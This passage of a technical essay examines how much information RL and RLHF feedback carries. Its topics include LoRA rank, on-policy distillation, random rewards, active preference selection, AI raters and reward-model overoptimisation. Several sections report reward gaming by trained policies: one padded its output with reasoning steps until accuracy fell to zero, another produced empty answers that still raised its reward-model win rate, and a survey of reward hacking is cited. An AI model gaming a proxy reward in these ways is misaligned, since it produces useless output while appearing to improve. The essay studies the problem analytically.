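If adapter size did track the amount of information, denser feedback would require a higher rank. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three kinds of reward: one mark per answer, one score per reasoning step, and one reward per token from a larger model. Rank 1 was about as accurate as full training with all three, reaching 55.0% against 55.3% with marks, a peak of 46.7% against 48.3% with step scores, and 42.7% against 42.0% with token rewards. Each run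 used only 1,600 answers and the test had only 100 problems, so the experiment can't rule out that a longer run with dense rewards would use up a rank-1 adapter's capacity.

An adapter's rank can matter for reasons other than how much information it can store. *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising the rank past a threshold can make GRPO training collapse. A small adapter may therefore do well partly because it limits how far a noisy update can move the policy.

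### Are a few bits enough if they concern the goal?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a task within tens of steps, which suggests that it isn't hopelessly short of information. A common explanation is that a mark concerns the goal, while most of the bits in a text concern incidental details. Morris and colleagues argue similarly that features of an answer unrelated to success are uncorrelated with the marks, so their effects cancel out over many samples. Supervised training has no marks to separate useful features from incidental ones, so the model has to store both.

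The comparison at 13 parameters fits this explanation, but the supervised model was learning from solutions it hadn't written, so it also had to imitate an unfamiliar style. Training on the model's own successful answers would be a fairer comparison. Proponents of the reply claim that such training works less well than policy gradients, even though it corrects the model at every token, and they take this as evidence that a few relevant bits are better than many irrelevant ones.

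This inference doesn't hold, because those corrections contain no extra information about the task. The policy wrote the tokens itself, so the only new information is which answers passed. The policy gradient formula multiplies ∇log π by 1 for a pass and by 0 for a fail. For a given prompt, training on fresh successes therefore has the same expected direction as a policy gradient without a baseline. If it performs worse, the cause must be something else, such as ignoring failures or reusing answers from an earlier version of the policy.

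The speed of reinforcement learning is also less puzzling if we count answers instead of steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, received 512 marks per step. Ten steps can therefore carry up to 5,120 bits, about 25 times what the 13-parameter update can hold. That could be plenty for choosing among behaviours that pretraining has already made likely, but it is far too little for learning a language from scratch. So the reply is plausible for narrow improvements to a capable model, though more information might still help.

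### Feedback at every token

On-policy distillation provides more information while still training the policy on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure. The policy, here called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The reward for a token is

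log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. This lets the teacher penalise the point where the reasoning went wrong. In one example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases that led to the mistake but gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer follows predictably from what came before.

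Qwen3's developers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point, a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started from a model that scored 60% and reached 70% in about 150 steps. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computing than further supervised training would have. The lower figure applies when a dataset of teacher solutions already exists, and the higher one includes the computing needed to produce it. Both depend on an extrapolation, since nobody ran the supervised training to 70%. Gernitis also cites the same work's claim of a 50- to 100-fold speed-up over reinforcement learning from marks.

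These savings don't account for the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation passes on what another model has already learned, so it can't replace marks where no suitable teacher exists. If the student gives each token the same probability as the teacher does, all the rewards are zero. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a teacher with higher scores may fail to help unless it has capabilities new to the student, and that the two models also need to reason in compatible ways.

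Denser feedback isn't always better. In Gernitis's experiment, a single mark per answer raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%, while token rewards raised it only to 43%. Token rewards measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether its answer is correct. The teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, but the student's were limited to 1,536.

Training with a score for each reasoning step gave the worst final result. Accuracy first rose to 48%, but the training rule added up the scores of all the remaining steps, so the policy could get a higher total by writing more steps. Eventually the policy filled the available space without giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero.

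### Rewards from coin tosses

Even a large improvement doesn't prove that the feedback taught the model anything about the task. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math could improve when they rewarded it for wrong answers or at random, though other model families benefited less consistently. Only the random rewards contained no information about correctness, since a learner could reverse the rewards for wrong answers.

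Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use random rewards to study what a model can learn without such information. A fair coin decides whether each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, and they prove that this reward has zero mutual information with correctness. The answer key can't affect the policy because the training never uses it. Two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys would start with the same prompts and answers and get the same coin flips, so their updates would be identical at every step.

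The researchers applied this to versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Each run lasted 500 steps and used generated arithmetic word problems. Early in pretraining, neither correct marks nor coin tosses helped, with average gains of 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Correct marks added 79.5 points on average, and coin tosses added 4.3. Shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text, the model scored 13.5% and coin tosses added 26.8 points.

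That last result comes from the best of twelve mid-training versions. Average changes from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Results also varied greatly between runs of the same version. Of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

Random rewards push the policy in no particular direction on average, since the expected value of ∇log π is zero. But individual updates still move it, and random movement can raise average accuracy. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of a right answer, and a run of random rewards moves it up or down by 2 with equal probability. From a pass rate of 13.5%, the policy ends at either 54% or 2%, an average of 28%. From 86.5%, the average falls to 72%. This example shows only that an average gain is possible. Mao and colleagues point out that the effect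 can raise or lower average accuracy and that their calculation doesn't predict the size of the gains.

The result of the random movement depends on the model. The researchers trained two versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same randomly rewarded answers. When the earlier version had written the answers, the average gain was 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The later version gained more from the same answers, so answer quality can't fully explain the difference.

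The prompt matters too. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, scores on real problems rose in some runs from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

One explanation is that the model already has most of what it needs. A mathematics question determines its answer, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from a mark, but a real model can improve by making better use of what it knows. The improvement may be superficial, though. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce correct answers it could already give more reliably. They also cut off every answer after 96 tokens, so a model that drifted towards shorter answers could score higher without getting better at arithmetic.

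Others have attributed such gains to memorised test questions. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards improved Qwen2.5 on freshly generated calculations, while random rewards did not. Mao and colleagues also used generated problems, so memorised answers probably do not explain their results, though OLMo-2's mid-training text included similar exercises.

A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. For the version from the end of pretraining, correct marks added 75 points more than random ones, so in that case the model did learn from the marks. The same control would show how much of TinyLoRA's gain on Qwen came from information about correctness.

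The amount of information per mark doesn't predict the gain from correct marks either. In tests by Mao and colleagues, two OLMo versions both scored 3.5% before training, a pass rate at which a mark carries about 0.22 bits. After training with correct marks, one version reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55% in its best run.

### Choosing the best of eight runs

Training on random rewards uses no information about correctness, but picking the best run afterwards does, because someone has to mark the finished models' answers. Choosing one of eight runs can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the answer key, and choosing one of N runs can convey at most log₂ N bits.

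The choice conveys so little because the eight models are already fixed. Comparing them took 1,600 marks in these experiments, 200 for each model, but the choice conveys only which of the eight was picked. Publishing all eight scores would reveal more, as would using earlier test results to decide how to set up the training.

Three bits can still make a large difference to the score. For the version from early mid-training, the average run ended at 40.3% and the best at 77.5%, so choosing the best run added 37 points over the average. If one model were perfect and another useless, one bit would be enough to choose between them.

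## Choosing the questions whose answers are uncertain

If each reply carries few bits, developers can try to ask questions whose replies carry more. This is the aim of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. In RLHF, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm picks two for a rater to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind. It matched a conventional system that used 200,000 comparisons, with fewer than 20,000 of its own.

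### An ensemble of 100 heads

The policy is a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. For each prompt, the system takes three steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs.
2. For each pair, 100 versions of the reward model predict the probability that the rater will choose the first answer.
3. The system sends the rater the pair for which these 100 predictions have the highest variance.

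After every 64 replies, it updates the reward model and the policy.

Training 100 separate reward models would take a lot of computation, so the versions share one large network and differ only in their heads, small networks that turn the large network's representation of an answer into a score. The extra heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each head has one part that training adjusts and another that keeps its random starting weights. All the heads are trained on the same replies from the rater, so they come to give similar scores to answers like those the rater has compared. On unfamiliar answers, the random parts still largely determine the scores, so the scores differ between heads. A separate head provides the scores that train the policy, so the 100 heads affect learning only through the choice of pairs.

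Disagreement among the heads is a rough measure of model uncertainty. It can miss some uncertainty because the heads share one network. If that network represents two answers identically, all the heads agree on 0.5, even if people would strongly prefer one answer. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty in deeper layers as a future improvement.

### Why disagreement matters more than unpredictability

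We can treat each head as a hypothesis about the rater's preferences. The information gain from a reply is then the entropy of the heads' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

| Heads' predictions that A wins | Entropy of the reply (bits) | Noise the heads expect (bits) | Expected gain (bits) | Variance among heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
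| All 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If all the heads give a reply of "A" a probability of 0.5, the reply is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it can't favour one head over another, so the learner finds out nothing about the preference. If half the heads predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but a reply of "A" raises the learner's confidence in the second group from 50% to 90%.

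The variance rule does a similar subtraction with squared errors instead of bits. When the average prediction is 0.5, the variance of the reply is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the third row, 0.09 of this is noise that each head predicts, and the remaining 0.16 is disagreement between the heads. The two measures can rank pairs differently. The last two rows have equal variance, but the final row has three times as much information because its heads predict less noise.

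*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy formula to construct a question instead of picking one from a list. Suppose a learner wants to find someone's favourite shade of blue and is mainly unsure how light it is. The best question offers one lighter and one darker shade, equally far from the learner's current best guess. Because the guess lies midway between them, the learner can't predict the reply. But anyone who knew the person's favourite shade could predict it fairly well, because the two options differ in lightness, which is what the learner is most unsure about.

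### The most and least informative pairs

Asghari and colleagues illustrate their rule with the highest-variance and lowest-variance pairs among 16 answers. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from food is positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

A rater might choose between the first two answers almost at random, so an algorithm that selected pairs with unpredictable ratings could easily pick them. But each head gives nearly the same score to two answers with the same meaning, so all the heads predict about 0.5, as in the first row of the table, and the variance across their predictions is close to zero.

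Another prompt is a question about the main reason for an American executive order on gold. The least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences. In the most informative pair, both answers give the same reason, but one supports it with a list of background points and the other with a quotation from the article. The rater's choice would therefore reveal something about the kind of explanation they prefer.

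The researchers produced these examples with the reward model's initial parameters, before it had received any feedback. At that point, how much the heads disagree depends mostly on how differently the shared network represents the two answers. The examples therefore show that the rule avoids near-duplicates, but they don't show that it can find questions that earlier feedback has left open.

### The noisy TV problem

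Curious agents seek surprise instead. An agent that rarely receives rewards from its environment can give itself a bonus for reaching situations it failed to predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) set this bonus equal to how surprising the next observation was, after compressing it into a set of features. Agents trained on this bonus alone often learned to play video games. One version outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games, although it never received the score during training.

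In a maze with nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Better predictions wouldn't solve this problem. If the television has 1,024 equally likely channels, each switch carries 10 bits of surprise even for an agent with a perfect model of the television. An unexplored corridor may also be surprising at first, but the surprise fades as the agent learns. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes the same point in terms of the value of information. Watching the television doesn't increase that value, even though the agent's prediction error is highest there and never falls.

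An early remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. But the reduction can be misleading if the agent measures it on a single random outcome. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin toss, observes heads (counted as 1), and raises its prediction to 0.6. Its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress, but its expected squared error on the next toss rises from 0.25 to 0.26.

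*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested both kinds of reward in an environment where some cells change at random. Rewarding raw prediction error failed completely. Rewarding one-step reductions in that error worked better but was still worse than random exploration, leaving the agent's model with an average error of 2.94 compared with 2.35.

In RLHF, the equivalent of the television is a pair of answers that raters have no settled preference between. An algorithm that chose pairs by entropy could keep asking about such pairs indefinitely. With an ensemble, the heads' predictions should converge on 0.5 as replies accumulate. The variance between their predictions then falls towards zero, and the system picks other pairs.

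### How much came from the choice of questions

Asghari and colleagues measured performance on 1,000 new prompts by win rate, the average probability that a rater prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, the usual procedure, in which the original model writes all the answers that the rater compares.

Besides choosing questions differently, the new system updates the policy after every batch, so later comparisons are between answers written by the improved policy. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers also tested an online version that updates just as often but sends the rater two of the 16 answers at random. They conclude that online updating and the choice of questions each bring large gains, but they show how much each contributes only as curves on a chart. Their tenfold figure is for the two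 combined, so not all of it comes from better questions.

A fourth method retrained the policy every 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 comparisons it was still equivalent to offline training.

Online updating also worked well only with a small positive constant added to every training signal the policy received. The signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats another answer, minus one half. Without the constant, performance improved and then collapsed. A constant should have no average effect on answers sampled from the policy itself, as we saw with baselines. It may matter here because the system samples each token from only the five most probable ones, so the constant makes those tokens more likely.

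Even the comparison with random pairs doesn't isolate the information in the replies, because the policy also trains on the pair the rater compared. A rule that picks more contrasting answers therefore changes the policy's training examples too.

The claimed thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. For each method, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. They project that their system would achieve with a million comparisons what offline training would achieve with a billion. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so this extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

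The projection is sensitive to the fitted values of the exponent b. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for offline training. If b were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold.

### A simulated rater who is also the judge

These experiments used a simulated rater instead of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored the two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, and a random draw decided the choice. Learning is easier in one respect, because the learner's own reward model assumes the same formula. The simulated rater also makes independent errors, never gets tired, and follows a single set of preferences.

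The same simulator calculated the win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would appear to improve. In an extreme example from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on a reward model's judgements. After 500 steps, all 16 of the answers they sampled were empty, but the policy's win rate according to that reward model had risen from 50% to over 70%.

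Using one simulator for everything still leaves a fair comparison between the two training methods, since both had to learn the same simulated preferences. We know from the tenfold figure how much faster one of them did so, but not how many comparisons by real people either would need, or whether those people would like the results.

Active selection may also give people harder questions. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or have too little in common. Their model therefore includes noise that increases with an item's distance from the person's ideal, and the most informative pairs in it are a moderate distance apart. The DeepMind simulator's error rate depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a rule that favours very different answers could work well with the simulator and less well with people.

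### Informative questions and useful training examples

Other recent studies compare active selection with random selection, and some find no benefit. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also used an ensemble of heads. For each prompt, they collected answers from a pool of 30 language models, chose two of the answers by one of several rules, and had another language model judge them. They used the resulting comparisons to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO.

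| Rule for choosing two answers | Policy's gain, average of four tests | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two answers that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: always one small and one large Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

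InfoMax is the closest to the DeepMind rule. It improved the reward model by 0.019 more than random selection did, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. For the policy, it was clearly worse than random selection. The researchers conclude that reducing uncertainty is a different goal from producing good training data, which needs pairs with a clear gap in quality.

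Nobody judged the comparisons in the last row. The method labels the larger model's answer as better every time, so the labels are completely predictable and carry no information about any rater. They produced the best policy and the worst reward model in the table. The policy can still benefit because the texts themselves differ, and training makes it write more like the stronger model. However, much of the policy's advantage came from one of the four tests, and it shrank considerably when the researchers replaced DPO with other algorithms.

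DPO uses each comparison both to learn what raters prefer and to change the policy. The DeepMind system can use different pairs for the two purposes. It sends uncertain pairs to the rater to improve the reward model, but in its online procedure, three quarters of the pairs that train the policy contrast high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. This may explain why choosing uncertain pairs helped the DeepMind system but hurt in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, although nobody has tested this directly.

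### When random selection is as good

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. In their harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini as the rater and judge, random selection gave higher win rates for all three policies: 85.5% against 78.5% for active selection, 85.1% against 66.4%, and 68.5% against 65.1%. With a strong open reward model instead, active selection was 4.4 points worse for one policy and within a point of random selection for the other two. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of questions and updates, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

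They suggest that modern models need little steering and that random pairs of their answers are already varied enough. Their selection rule first picks the prompts for which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs whose answers differ most in DPO score, which is how much training has already raised an answer's probability. But neither step measures uncertainty about the rater.

A large gap usually means that the policy has already learned the preference. At a gap of 4.6, the model is 99% sure of the reply, so the reply carries at most 0.08 bits if that confidence is justified. A reply that confirms the prediction also has only a fiftieth as much effect as it would with no gap, because DPO's update is proportional to one minus the probability of the observed choice. The large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came instead from comparing answers by stronger and weaker models,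 so the null result is weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement.

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that a rule of this kind, choosing pairs with large predicted gaps, did well in the first round on Llama-2 but then fell behind random selection. They suggest that early predictions are often wrong, so asking about a confident one can expose a mistake, while later the confident predictions are mostly correct and the replies only confirm them.

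Their own rule, ActiveDPO, favors comparisons that would change the policy's parameters in directions earlier comparisons haven't covered, so it comes closer to measuring model uncertainty. Choosing 50 pairs from 3,000 in each round, it produced policies with higher rewards than random selection did, for three language models and two tasks. Lin and colleagues expect the differences between selection methods to shrink for larger models and very noisy data. As at DeepMind, a reward model both provided the labels and scored the results.

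Active selection had one clear benefit in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. When they trained a small Gemma model with a safety reward model, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general tests by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviation of the average for random selection was 15.9 points across three runs, which suggests that a few runs collapsed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

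Selecting questions by disagreement is almost as old as RLHF. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose questions on which a small ensemble of reward models disagreed. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note that this made performance worse on some of the tasks. They estimate uncertainty without an ensemble, from the curvature of the loss around the fitted parameters of the reward model's last layer. If changing a parameter hardly affects the loss, the data have not determined that parameter's value. Their selection rule favors both uncertain comparisons and strong answers.

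With 1,400 comparisons and a very small language model, the best combination raised the reward model's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7%, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random selection. That setting gave no weight to uncertainty when choosing the second answer in a pair, and giving it full weight lowered accuracy to 58.7%. The results for 3,500 comparisons come from single runs, and random selection did worse than it had with 1,400, so the size of the improvement is unreliable.

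Better selection rules may still help. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing rules use criteria from classical experimental design that don't suit comparisons. They report that two algorithms designed for comparisons needed fewer labels on both real and synthetic preference data.

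## A rater whom a model can already predict

A learner that has asked enough good questions can predict most of a rater's answers, and its developers may then use the predictions instead of the rater. RLHF already works this way, since the reward model scores far more responses than people read. The predictions can train a policy, but they add no new information about the rater, and they may become less accurate as the policy changes.

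### Labels computed from labels

Information theory has a general result about such substitutes, the data-processing inequality. Suppose a rater with preferences θ answers some questions, and a reward model fitted to these answers labels new examples. If the answers are the model's only source of information about the rater, then

information about θ in the new labels ≤ information about θ in the rater's answers

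A reward model's labels add no information about the rater beyond the answers it was fitted to, because anyone who has those answers could fit the same model and work out the labels without consulting the rater again. Say the rater errs 10% of the time and makes 1,000 comparisons, which carry at most 530 bits. The reward model could then label a million pairs, but those labels together would still carry at most 530 bits about the rater. An analyst who counted them as a million independent replies would be far too confident about the rater's preferences.

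Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) illustrate the limit in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label a collection of comparisons, trained a reward model on the labels, used it to clean up the data, and repeated the process. With no new human labels, the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations, rose from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds. When they added human labels for 1% of the full dataset in each round, accuracy reached 87.7%.

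The inequality still allows accuracy to rise without new answers, because a model may not have used all the information in the old ones. In another run, a reward model with 89.6% accuracy relabelled the whole dataset, and a new model trained on the result scored 91.8%.

A policy can learn from computed labels because its behavior doesn't yet match them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) took labels from a probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, a policy trained on these labels with DPO did worse than one trained on 50,000 original labels but better than one trained on random labels. With IPO, the policy trained on the probe's labels did better than both of the others, possibly because the probe had smoothed out some of the random errors in the original labels.

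### AI raters with knowledge of their own

A large language model used as a rater also has information from its training text. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's labels had a starting accuracy of 74.7% on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR, a set of summaries, with only written instructions and a few examples. If the errors are random, 74.7% accuracy corresponds to 0.18 bits per comparison about the human choice. The data-processing inequality still holds, with the training text counted as one of the sources.

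An AI rater may also know something about the answer that the human doesn't, such as that a date in it is wrong. The AI's label can then be better than the human's but a poor prediction of it. Developers can also divide the work between AI and human raters. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first system to use AI feedback, in 2022, combined AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness.

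### When it is worth asking

The value of asking a rater differs from the amount of information in the reply. Suppose an AI can take an action that scores 1 if the rater would approve and −3 if not. It can also do nothing, which scores 0, or ask first, which subtracts 0.1 from its score. If it asks, it acts only when the rater approves. If the probability of approval is p, the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) for acting without asking and p − 0.1 for asking first.

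| Predicted approval | Entropy of the reply (bits) | Value of acting | Value of doing nothing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.29 | −2.80 | 0 | −0.05 |

When the chance of approval, p, is 95%, asking is worth 0.05 more than acting, but at 99% it is worth 0.07 less. Asking avoids an expected loss of 3(1 − p), so it breaks even with acting when the chance of refusal is 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. The reply has the same entropy at 5% as at 95%, but at 5% asking is worth less than doing nothing, because the rater will probably refuse and the AI will do nothing anyway.

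The threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss from a wrong action were 300 instead of 3, asking would be better than acting whenever the chance of refusal was above 0.033%. So a rater can be highly predictable and still worth consulting. The calculation covers only the current decision, but a surprising refusal could also improve later forecasts.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, applied similar reasoning to scientific peer review. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, and a selection rule decided which aspects to take from a human reviewer instead. In the linear version of their model, the value of a human rating depends on the aspect's weight in the final score and on the uncertainty that remains after the AI's rating. If these remaining uncertainties are independent, a human rating reduces the expected squared error by

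weight² × remaining variance

An aspect with a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1 is then worth 0.25. One with a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 4 is harder to predict but worth only 0.04.

On about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, the method used 20% to 30% of the human ratings and predicted final scores about as well as full human review did. It may reduce working time by less than that, since a reviewer has to read much of a paper to judge even one aspect. Most of the rules tested chose the same aspects for every paper, so they couldn't adjust to an unusual paper.

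### How a forecast goes stale

A reward model that accurately predicted raters' preferences when developers collected the feedback may become less accurate, because training changes the AI's answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this loss of accuracy a reward-model generalization gap. Suppose raters compared only answers of 50 to 200 words and preferred the longer ones. The reward model may then give a very high score to a 2,000-word answer, although no rater has seen one that long.

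Optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 equally good answers receive scores with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2. This overrating grows as the system searches through more answers.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against them. The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem in methods without a separate reward model, where it sometimes appears before the first pass through the data ends. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows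 the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of feedback. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the improvement in average quality is at most

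σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about any others. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 log n) above the average, a distance that grows very slowly with n. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Developers should therefore let K grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K wastes feedback and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

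To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 99.2%, so the data are stronger evidence that the gains grow slowly than that they follow a particular formula. The growth was still slow when noise changed about a third of the labels.

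The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A developer who has only the reward model must collect more human feedback to find where its score diverges from true quality. The researchers' mathematical model also leaves out the decline after the peak. Its ideal forecaster predicts average quality for any answer it has no information about, so optimising against it never does harm on average. Real reward models extrapolate instead, and can be wrong with high confidence.

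### Mixing human and AI labels

Many developers now collect a small number of human labels and many AI labels. The method of Xu and colleagues directs people to the comparisons that the AI probably got wrong. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the comparisons, and the developers train a reward model on these labels.
2. They sort the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the labels.
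3. Where it disagrees most strongly, they reverse the label without asking anyone. People label the comparisons that come next.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. Then they return to step 2.

Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with human labels for 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with human labels for 7%. Xu and colleagues then used the final reward models to label the full datasets and trained policies on those labels with DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won against the model before DPO.

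| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues say their method beat purely human labels because it removes noisy examples. But the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the table doesn't show that people would prefer the results. And on TL;DR, purely human labels were only one point better than GPT-4o's.

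The human labels also did little without the rest of the method. When the researchers neither repeated them nor discarded doubtful AI labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 75.8% after five rounds, hardly better than with no human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that adding a few human labels to many AI labels doesn't usually correct the AI's biases and may reinforce them. Known biases include favouring longer answers, answers from similar models and whichever answer comes first.

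Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 50% of the time and an AI judge chooses it 70% of the time. If a developer pools 1,000 human labels with 99,000 AI labels, the result is 69.8%. But the developer could also have the AI label the 1,000 comparisons that people judged, find that the AI's figure is 20 percentage points too high, and subtract 20 points from the AI's figure for the rest. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which removes the bias on average.

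The human sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the AI and the people disagree on 20% of comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the 1,000 human labels alone. A developer would need about 1,540 human labels to do as well without the AI, so in this example the 99,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 540 more human labels. Another million AI labels would hardly help.

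Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Let n be the number of human labels in a training batch, B the size of the AI's bias in the training update, and S the variance per human label that AI labels can't remove. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight on the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and the expected squared error is a times that of the best unbiased method. If B² is one ninth of S/n, the best weight is 0.1 and the error falls by 90%. If B² is nine times S/n, the weight is 0.9 and the error falls by only 10%. Since nobody knows B in advance, the developer has to estimate it from human labels, so they remain necessary even when the AI turns out to be accurate. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for reward models, DPO and GRPO, on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

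Other results favour using human labels to correct or guide an AI. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that image generators trained on corrected AI labels matched or beat those trained on human labels alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models label each comparison after seeing similar comparisons with human-verified labels.

### Predictable mistakes

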